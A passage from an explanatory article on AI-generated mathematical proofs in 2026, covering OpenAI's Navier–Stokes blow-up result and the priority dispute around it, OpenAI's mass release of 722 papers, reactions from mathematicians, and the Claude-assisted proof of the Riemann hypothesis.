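| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI twice | Finishes the Lean check and tells Buckmaster about the proof |
| 7 September | Release their results, with a statement by Buckmaster | |
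| 8 September | | Releases the Navier–Stokes proof |

Buckmaster wrote in his statement that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to reach the Clay problem through a smooth force. He did not believe that a model would find that route within days of seeing the problem. He says OpenAI first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, but he learned during the calls that a whole team had been involved and had tried easier problems first. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. When he asked about this, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer on whether it had trained on their sessions. He declined a proposal that OpenAI publish the day after he did, and another that he alone, without Alpöge, write a paper presenting OpenAI's result. Live Science's *Why would you ruin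 your career* takes its title from the reply he says he received when he threatened to go public. He added that he was accusing nobody and did not know whether OpenAI had used their data.

OpenAI replied that it contacted the pair on 6 September because the rumour had led it to believe that they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It says it offered to release the two results together and recognise their priority in a joint announcement, and learned only then that their result concerned the forced Euler equations. It also offered to show them all its prompts, and later the proof. According to OpenAI, neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this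 out. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler results differ, since its own has no outside force. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and congratulated them on a "remarkable mathematical achievement".

The word "forced" is weak evidence of a leak, because the official problem description includes two forced versions, statements C and D, and anyone who tries all four statements will try them. The question about training data is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI leaves it open and outsiders cannot examine the data. Neither side disputes that the rumour set off OpenAI's effort. Even a mistaken belief that others had succeeded was useful, because it made the problem look solvable and worth millions of dollars of computing.

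Both sides built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who took no part in the quarrel. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. "We're a little bit in shock," Córdoba told Scientific American. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

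### Was it the right problem?

The speed of the discovery impressed many specialists more than the theorem did. In Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but said that "the most important problem is unsolved". Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, without a force designed for the purpose. Córdoba defended the forced version, arguing that every known fluid is subject to some outside force.

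Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that OpenAI's vortex can blow up only with a special kind of force. They showed that a flow cannot blow up under a zero or "analytic" force if its core is perfectly symmetric about its axis and its average around the axis grows no faster than certain rates. OpenAI's construction has both features. An analytic function's values in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, because it is zero outside a bounded region but not everywhere.

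The first half of their argument is short. If the force is analytic, the velocity is also analytic at each moment before the blow-up. Because the core is exactly symmetric, rigidity then makes the whole flow symmetric, so it cannot contain the waves that OpenAI's construction needs. The longer second half shows that a symmetric flow with these growth rates stays finite.

Howlett concluded that the loophole would never close without a completely new idea. The theorem does show that the force cannot be removed from OpenAI's particular vortex. But it covers only flows with those two features, and in other settings waves on ever finer scales can produce a singularity without a force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* had already proved this for a fluid without friction.

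### From an approximate solution to an exact one

The unforced Navier–Stokes result of 20 November used the other main route, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as one of the paths that experts had expected to work.

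The approximate solution is discretely self-similar, meaning that the flow repeats itself at ever smaller scales. A symmetry of the equations makes this possible. Shrinking a flow by a factor of λ, multiplying its speeds by λ and running it λ² times as fast gives another solution. Suppose λ is 2 and the flow takes one second to become a half-size copy of its starting state, moving twice as fast. The next round takes a quarter of a second, the one after that a sixteenth, and so on. Infinitely many rounds fit into 4/3 seconds, and the speed doubles in each.

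In outline, the method has five steps:

1. **Zoom in with the flow.** In coordinates that shrink along with it, the blow-up becomes a pattern that repeats for ever at an ordinary size, and a computer can handle that.
2. **Compute a pattern** that nearly satisfies the equations in these coordinates.
3. **Bound the error.** The computer replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain it, so that rounding cannot hide a mistake.
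4. **Prove that an exact solution is nearby.** The same reasoning works for the square root of 2. Since 1.414² is just below 2 and 1.415² is just above it, a number whose square is exactly 2 must lie between them, even though nobody has written out all its digits. For a fluid the proof has to control infinitely many quantities at once, and this is where most of the analysis goes.
5. **Undo the zoom**, which turns the endless repetition back into a blow-up at a finite time.

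Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the release consisted of a 79-page paper and about 600,000 lines of Lean. The Lean proof assumes that a suitable numerical pattern exists. As of 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had not published the file containing the pattern, so others could not yet check the whole proof. They had published only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would let others confirm later that nobody had changed it. The paper credits Anthropic's Claude models with help throughout.

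The separate Euler proof with Coiculescu was released the same day. OpenAI already had a proof of unforced blow-up for Euler, but Tao described the new one as human-readable, and it also has a Lean version. He thought the Navier–Stokes paper was readable in a technical sense and its strategy was broadly clear, but that somebody still had to write a proper, professional proof.

### Tao's warning

On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao used this problem as his example of how AI could hold back a field by solving its central question. He said that engineers and weather forecasters do not need the answer. Fluid simulation is mature, and its limits are well understood in practice. The problem mattered to mathematicians as a source of new methods. Until recently, it had been on course to become a model of AI-assisted work, with AI tools helping to solve it and to prepare the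 next round of progress. Tao now saw a growing chance that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear first and spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He returned to the point in his post of 7 September, where he called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for understanding.

The race produced the kind of writing he feared. Alpöge and Buckmaster had wanted several more weeks to make their September papers readable, but released them early because of the rumours. Buckmaster called the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for it. The unforced Navier–Stokes paper also came out unpolished because, as Faisal quotes Buckmaster saying in November, "after last time, we couldn't risk waiting".

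Other mathematicians then did much of the explaining. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) presents the construction of OpenAI's vortex more accessibly, with a new and simpler model of the core. Part II, which followed in November, covers the waves. The two specialists spent part of the autumn on this valuable work, explaining what a machine had found in four days. They claim no original mathematical contribution in either part.

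So far, the problem is still producing new ideas. Constantin and colleagues found their theorem by asking why OpenAI's vortex needs a force. The October paper on fluid in a porous material borrows directly from the method of OpenAI's Euler proof to remove the force from a problem where earlier blow-ups had needed one. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), which rules out another family of possible singularities, says that OpenAI's paper "already provides fresh ideas and valuable information" for the field. All of this work appeared within about two months, and it came from people who had studied these equations for years before September and could read the proof.

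## OpenAI's release of 372 groups of results, October 2026

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. It had released a single result in May and ten in August. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that he needed more time to digest what had happened. He had worked in the 1990s and early 2000s on percolation theory, the study of how randomly placed links join up into large clusters. The release contained solutions to several percolation problems that he had been unable to solve.

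### Papers, families and problems

OpenAI's repository sorts the papers into 372 numbered groups, or "families", each covering one problem or a few related ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and 50 papers in 37 families for combinatorics. The numbering skips some values, such as 123 and 163, so the highest family number, which is at least 376, exceeds the total.

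Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent, or roughly 234 full solutions and 100 partial ones. Some papers only add to another paper in the same family, although Häggström described every paper as solving a famous open problem. Neither 722 nor 372 is therefore a count of solved problems. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples. The release covers 90 problems from a ranking of the "top 500" in mathematics that AI systems drew up.

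Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* highlights two papers on versions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in many directions. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in 2026 largely for proving another version with Joshua Zahl. A lighter paper is about winning Snaky, a relative of noughts and crosses, in 21 moves. The table gives more examples from the index and from a list that Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, published the next day in *The Mathocalypse*.

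| Question | Answer in the release |
|---|---|
| How many colours does the plane need if no two points one unit apart may share a colour? | At least six |
| Can some algorithm always tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions? | No |
| Can random choices help a program that has very little memory? | No, an ordinary program can do the same with about as little memory |
| How many steps does it take to multiply two large n-by-n matrices? | About n^2.25 are enough, against about n^2.37 before |
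| Can a computer multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps? | Yes |

The last answer breaks a barrier that, according to Aaronson, had stood since the 1960s, but it makes little practical difference. The new method replaces log n with (log n)^0.9999999999999, though the number of nines is approximate. Even for numbers with 10^80 digits, that exponent would reduce the work by less than a trillionth. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results.

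### About three hours of computing per result

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model, which the company had introduced with the Navier–Stokes proof. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI put the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The work on Navier–Stokes had used 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many.

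OpenAI had posed about 4,000 major open problems to the model. It published results on about 9 percent of them and full solutions to about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues point out that these rates are far below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. But the company did disclose how many problems it had tried, which it had not done in August. If a failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, each group of results cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000. Epoch AI had paid about $10,000 per solution in its September test, on a much shorter list of Erdős problems.

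OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Leech and colleagues object to calling such compressed summaries "reasoning traces". Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment without the model, and they cannot judge how much the wording of the unpublished prompts helped. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly.

By 10 October, 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues. Two days earlier, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) had given a much lower share, 22 percent (162 of the 722 manuscripts). The two counts may use different units, since 162 would be 44 percent of the 372 groups of results. OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them and warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

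### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

which is finite when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s, where it has infinitely many zeros. Apart from the obvious ones, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis places every one of them on the centre line of the strip. A quasi-Riemann hypothesis asks for less, namely that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the strip's edges.

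OpenAI's paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros come in pairs placed symmetrically about the centre line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either:

```
known since 1896:       0   <  real part  <  1
October 2026:           1/8 ≤  real part  ≤  7/8
Riemann hypothesis:            real part  =  1/2
```

This rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip's width, but a zero could still lie as far as 3/8 from the centre line. Earlier theorems had ruled out zeros only in a thin region along each edge, whose width tends to 0 further up the strip, so they could not exclude zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

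The difference affects how accurately we can estimate the number of primes below a large number x. The largest real part of any zero determines how far off the standard estimate can be. The new theorem limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), and the full hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the estimate could be off by 10^21 under the new theorem, but only by 10^12 under the full hypothesis. Before October, nobody had proved a bound of the form x^θ with any fixed θ below 1.

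The theorem also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had complicated much of number theory. The 199-page proof introduces a new sieve, a method of counting numbers by filtering out those with unwanted factors. According to the paper, its contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible.

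OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing. They are more confident that the result is correct than they are about how much computing it took. The theorem takes only nine lines to state in Lean and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so the Lean statement is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

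The number theorist Frank Calegari is quoted as calling the theorem a very strong intermediate result. He wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November.

### The Unique Games conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed this conjecture in 2002. A unique game has many variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values, and many rules. Each rule links two variables in such a way that the value of one determines the value of the other. Suppose there are five values, 0 to 4, and that counting past 4 returns to 0:

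```
y = x + 1        z = y + 2        x = z + 2
```

These rules are consistent because going round the loop adds 5, which returns x to its starting value. If the last rule were x = z + 1, at most two of the three rules could hold at once.

It is easy to check whether all the rules of a game can hold at once by picking a value for x, following the rules from variable to variable, and trying the next value if a contradiction appears. This method fails when even a few rules are wrong, because following one wrong rule makes every later value unreliable. Khot conjectured that no efficient method works in this case unless P equals NP.

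The paper proves this for any two small positive numbers ε and δ. Its proof converts every instance of 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a unique game with a fixed number of possible values. If the puzzle has a solution, some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's rules; otherwise, no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ. If both numbers are 0.01, a fast method for distinguishing games where at least 99 percent of the rules can be satisfied from those where at most 1 percent can would also solve 3SAT quickly. P would then equal NP, because 3SAT is as hard as any problem whose answers can be checked quickly.

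The conjecture became famous for what it implies about approximation. Many practical problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers settle for answers that are provably close to the best. Two of the standard examples concern networks:

- **Max-Cut** asks for a division of a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible running between them. A method published by Michel Goemans and David Williamson in 1995 always achieves at least about 87.8 percent of the maximum.
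- **Vertex Cover** asks for the smallest set of points that touches every link. One can repeatedly take a link that the set doesn't touch yet and add both its ends. The best set must contain at least one of the two, so the result is at most twice as large as necessary.

Researchers looked for better guarantees for decades. If the Unique Games conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than 87.8 percent for Max-Cut or any fixed factor below two for Vertex Cover. The conjecture implies similar limits for a whole class of problems, and semidefinite programming, a standard technique, already reaches the limit for many of them. The conjecture would explain why so many searches for better methods had stalled, but many specialists doubted that it was true.

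Separate papers in the same family prove the limits for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover from established theorems, without relying on the conjecture, so those limits would still hold even if someone found a fault in the main paper. The main result also has a Lean proof.

### What readers found

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, was one of the first specialists to look at the Unique Games paper. She is married to Aaronson and has tried to prove the conjecture for as long as he has known her. "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics," she told him that night. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper used earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not apply. She had to ask Astra, another OpenAI model, to state the basic properties of one component, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper.

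Moshkovitz was describing bad exposition, but the mathematics was also difficult. The proof depends on a strange new recursive code unlike either of the two usual ones. Moshkovitz still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist. She also saw a lot to learn from the paper. Aaronson thought she could feel vindicated, since she had never doubted that the conjecture was true.

Aaronson's impression on 7 October was that humans had understood almost none of the proofs. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. They regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. Seventeen faults among 722 papers is about 2 percent, but this figure is a minimum because hardly anyone could have read many of the papers by then. It also excludes papers that repeat known results. No one had yet confirmed in general that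 the Lean statements matched the original problems.

Some papers also depend on others in the release. The 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions uses two new theorems from elsewhere in the collection. Neither theorem had outside confirmation when Leech and colleagues wrote, so verifying the result also required checking the proofs of both theorems.

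### "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done"

The Association for Human Mathematics had formed in September to protect the subject "from the jaws of AI companies" (founding announcement, Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text, and can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, of whom 654 used no AI in their research, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

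The day after the release, the group responded in a statement that appears in the Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026) and that Tao republished on his blog. Besides saying that nobody had asked, the group rejected the idea that the papers advanced mathematics. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

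In an update to *The Mathocalypse* on 9 October, Aaronson asked readers to imagine G. H. Hardy demanding to know who asked Ramanujan for all his bizarre identities. He pointed out that the association speaks only for its members, but agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

The joke is a good answer to the sentence it mocks, since mathematicians have never needed an invitation to prove theorems. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about 700 files. Ramanujan sent Hardy results mostly without proofs, and working through his notebooks took other people decades, though they did it willingly. Aaronson expects new uses to come from the 372 sets of results once mathematicians understand the ideas in them, and he wants human understanding to remain central to mathematics. He and the association differ mainly over whether a correct proof is worth having before anyone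 understands it.

The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group grew out of OpenAI's reply to a critical statement by mathematicians, but that its members take no money from the company and are independent of it. The Institute for Advanced Study provides their technical support.

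According to the association, the group began its first advice by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. In its announcement, OpenAI credits the group only with advice on how to release results, and says it is important to keep testing internal models on mathematics. If the association's account is correct, OpenAI followed the group's advice on publishing but rejected its advice on testing. OpenAI also promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases, and to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

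Students at the California Institute of Technology had already faced a similar dispute. Quanta Magazine reports that they planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems, and that Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million. About 2,000 people signed a letter against it, and about 2,000 applied to take part or judge. After Tao and the Caltech professor Sergei Gukov got the two sides talking, and both companies had left, the organisers changed the task to finding new proofs of old theorems whose existing proofs are long and hard to follow, including one from 1963 that runs to more than 250 pages.

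### Many milestones at once

Earlier arguments about AI and famous conjectures were about single results. People asked whether the unit distance conjecture was well known enough, or whether a Navier–Stokes proof with an outside force had solved the right problem. Such objections matter less with about 234 claimed solutions, because more than a hundred would remain even if half turned out to be wrong, already known or unimportant. One lucky guess could not explain that many, and since the number of attempts is known, readers can estimate how often the model succeeds.

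The number of results does not make any one problem more famous, and it makes each result harder to assess. Nine mathematicians wrote the companion paper that explained and simplified OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Nine people for each of the 372 groups would take more than 3,000 people, many of them in fields with only a few specialists. Correctness is one of the four conditions for saying that AI proved a famous conjecture, and Lean can establish it for hundreds of results at a time, but people still have to work out which ideas are new and explain them.

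The pace also leaves less time for each result. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's late-1970s conjecture that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated like the determinant of an n-by-n table of numbers but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, and Anthropic's gives the stronger bound.

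The next day OpenAI proved that 2.25, the exponent for multiplying matrices that it had reached seven weeks earlier, in October, is the lowest possible. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP. He learned of OpenAI's proof between dinner and dessert, while he and his guests were still trying to take in the VP and VNP proofs. The four-day-old proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt like old news to him.

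## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The quasi-Riemann theorem that OpenAI released in October did not rule out zeros of the zeta function up to 3/8 from the centre line of the critical strip. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved that every zero in the strip lies on that line.

### The zeta function and its zeros

Leonhard Euler discovered that the sum that defines the zeta function equals a product over the primes:

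```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
     = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …
```

Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* that the sum and the product agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The factor for 2 supplies the terms for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the factor for 3 supplies those for 1, 3, 9 and so on, and multiplying all the factors produces each whole number once. For s = 2, the sum is π²/6, about 1.645, and the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 alone give 1.595. The function therefore carries information about the primes, although they don't appear in its definition as a sum.

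At s = 1 and below, the sum grows without limit. Alternating the signs avoids this problem:

```
(1 − 2/2^s) ζ(s) = 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − 1/4^s + …
```

The right side converges whenever s is positive, so dividing by the bracket extends ζ to values of s between 0 and 1. At s = 1/2, the right side is about 0.605 and the bracket is about −0.414, so ζ(1/2) is about −1.46. The formula also works for complex numbers s = σ + it with σ above 0. The term 1/n^s is an arrow of length 1/n^σ, turned through an angle that depends on t and n. Riemann extended ζ to every complex number except 1.

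A zero is a value of s at which ζ(s) = 0. The obvious ones are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The first of the others is at about 1/2 + 14.135i, where the arrows, with alternating signs, cancel exactly. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have the same real part:

```
if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2
```

### What the hypothesis tells us about primes

Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. Adding up 1/log t for t up to x gives the logarithmic integral, li(x), the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

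The hypothesis limits how large this error can ever be. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

```
| number of primes up to x − li(x) |  <  √x · log x / (8π)
```

At one million the right side is about 550. The actual error is 24 percent of that, as plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis is solved, what changes?* points out. The bound grows much more slowly than the number of primes:

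| x | Primes up to x | Error of li(x) | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one million | 78,498 | 130 | about 550 |
| one billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | about 26,000 |
| one trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |

Mathematicians have proved that the number of primes up to x overtakes the estimate li(x) at some point no later than about 1.4 × 10^316. Up to 10^19, however, the estimate is always higher, and anyone judging by those values would expect this to continue. Counting primes could never have settled the question, because no computer will ever list them as far as 10^316.

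Hundreds of theorems that had been proved only on the assumption that the hypothesis is true are now fully proved. The proof doesn't endanger encryption, despite much speculation online. Anyone trying to break a code could already have assumed the hypothesis, and knowing how evenly the primes are spread does not help to factor a particular large number.

### The generalized hypothesis

Apart from 2, every prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4. Below one million there are 39,175 of the first kind and 39,322 of the second. To study the two groups separately, mathematicians give each term of the zeta sum a weight that depends on the remainder:

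```
L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …
```

This is a Dirichlet L-function, and there are others for every possible divisor. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is that their zeros lie on the same line. According to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), it implies that when the primes up to x are sorted by remainder, the count in each group differs from its estimate by only about √x. The original hypothesis is the case in which every weight is 1.

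Alpöge's proof covers both the original and the generalized hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* states that it applies to every zero of a Dirichlet L-function "with real part strictly between 0 and 1". One use is testing whether a number is prime. In the 1970s, Gary Miller devised a test that works quickly if the generalized hypothesis is true. In that case, a 100-digit number that passes about 106,000 short trials must be prime. The practical gain is small because another test, known since 2002, is provably fast without any hypothesis.

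Many mathematicians use the word "generalized" for a much larger family of functions, which the November proof does not cover. Alpöge expected the method to extend further, and within nine days Axiom Math (2026) had extended it. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* proved the corresponding statement for many larger number systems, each with its own zeta function. A system is totally real if the equation that defines it has only real solutions. The new theorem covers the system defined by x³ − 4x + 1 = 0, which has three real solutions. The statement is still unproven for the system defined by x³ = 2, because two of that equation's three solutions are complex.

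### The simpler setting

Alpöge is a number theorist who came to Anthropic from the Harvard Society of Fellows. He has written that as a student he secretly planned to work on this problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool it might need.

Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis before the November proof, which took a different route. Anthropic described its August result on the zeros as an unintended by-product of asking the model to resolve the hypothesis. The result raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

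Alpöge began in what he calls a toy setting. His description is terse, but the setting appears to be the version of the hypothesis for finite number systems, which mathematicians proved long ago. For example, when only remainders on division by 5 are kept, eight of the 25 possible pairs (x, y) satisfy y² = x³ + x + 1. The expected number is about five, one for each value of x. For almost every prime p, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 4.5 when p is 5. The Riemann hypothesis gives the same kind of square-root bound on an error for primes. André Weil proved the finite version for all curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in the 1970s.

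In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove such bounds. Suppose the equation has solutions at N different values of x. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of them, and not just once but m times. For example, (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3, because its derivative is zero there as well. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so

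```
m · N ≤ D,   which gives   N ≤ D/m
```

The repetitions, which mathematicians call multiplicity, make the bound sharp. When m is about √p, the error in the bound falls to about √p.

Nobody knew how to do the same for ordinary primes. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and a whole number has no variable to differentiate. Alpöge wrote that he had a new, very short proof of the finite version, and that he and Claude set out to combine its idea with Stepanov's.

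### Claude's suggestion

According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the timeline in Alpöge's four-page statement runs from 6 October to 16 November. The first entry, a determinant modelled on Stepanov's method, has the same date as OpenAI's release of 722 papers. This may not be a coincidence, since Alpöge praised OpenAI for including an argument about Siegel zeros, which he says he recognised at once as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. By 20 October he had settled on the sum over primes that he wanted to bound.

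To replace multiplicity, he and Claude turned to theta functions, such as

```
1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + 2q¹⁶ + …
```

where the exponents are the square numbers. Theta functions have symmetries that the formula does not make obvious. A theta lift uses one to turn a highly symmetric function belonging to one group of symmetries into a function belonging to another group. Each lift could imitate one more degree of multiplicity, so the pair looked at doing several in a row.

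Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion about how many lifts to use. Mathematicians usually apply one lift or a short series of them, but Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand when X is one million. In hindsight the number is natural, since Stepanov's multiplicity is also about the square root of the size of the problem. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He says he had not mastered automorphic forms on larger groups, for example.

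According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine reported that most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge's work involved months of repeated, expert-guided effort. The only detailed account of that work is Alpöge's own, and Claude compiled his timeline, so outsiders can't yet tell who proposed each step.

The proof came together late on Sunday 15 November. Alpöge wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask hypothetically whether he could announce such a proof, and learned that there was "a constraint to respect". Alpöge did not explain the constraint. He released the proof on Friday 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, as Maier notes. He called the timing horrible, rejected what he described as the obvious cynical view of it, and took responsibility for being unable to wait any longer.

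### What is known of the argument

The hard part of the argument is proving an upper bound on a certain sum over primes. It is comparatively easy to show that any zero off the critical line would violate that bound.

*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* gives a compact description of the hard part. The proof forms a determinant, a single number calculated from a table of numbers, out of the chained theta lifts. It then shows that the determinant can be neither too large nor too small. A simple argument in the style of Pafnuty Chebyshev, who studied primes in the 1850s, illustrates how two such bounds can yield information about primes. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides this number, so it is at least

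```
11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189
```

It is also less than 4^10, or 1,048,576, so the product of those primes is too. The same comparison with larger numbers gives an upper limit on how many primes any range can contain.

Chebyshev's upper and lower bounds are far apart, so they constrain the primes only loosely. In the new proof, the main terms of the two bounds are equal and cancel, leaving a very precise estimate for the primes. Divisibility probably plays a similar part, since one entry in Alpöge's timeline concerns numbers that are made from theta functions and are divisible by high powers of certain primes.

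The sum in question gives each power of a prime p the weight log p and every other number the weight zero. Writing Λ(n) for the weight of n, and γ for Euler's constant, about 0.577, the estimate for the sum is

```
sum of Λ(n) · (y/n − 1) for n up to y   ≈   y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π
```

For y = 10, the left side is 9.114 and the right side is 9.092. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the two sides never differ by more than about 0.046 × √y, apart from a negligible term. A zero with real part 0.6 would make the difference oscillate between positive and negative values, with swings that grow like y^0.6.

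Because the swings go both ways, a limit on one side is enough to rule out the zero. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), a guide with links to the Lean code, sets out the steps:

1. **Limit the primes from above.** For a positive combination of such sums, the excess over the estimate stays below y^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The proof establishes this for every y in certain ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), such as 10^100 to 10^150, and finds such ranges arbitrarily far out.
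2. **Exclude zeros to the right.** A zero with real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum over this limit within one of the ranges.
3. **Reflect.** Because the zeros in the strip are symmetric about its centre line, there are none to the left either.

The first step needs the most advanced mathematics in the proof. Tao thought, on a very early reading, that the proof drew on "the full power of modern developments" in the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. Arithmetic geometry uses geometric methods to study equations in whole numbers and fractions. The Langlands programme is a collection of theorems and conjectures that match automorphic forms with Galois representations. Automorphic forms are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and Galois representations describe symmetries among the solutions of equations. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by establishing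 part of one such match.

The theta lifts carry automorphic forms from group to group. The Galois representations attached to these forms turn the question of how large the errors can be into one about the size of certain algebraic objects. Iwasawa theory, which follows such objects through an infinite tower of number systems, then gives bounds on their size. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

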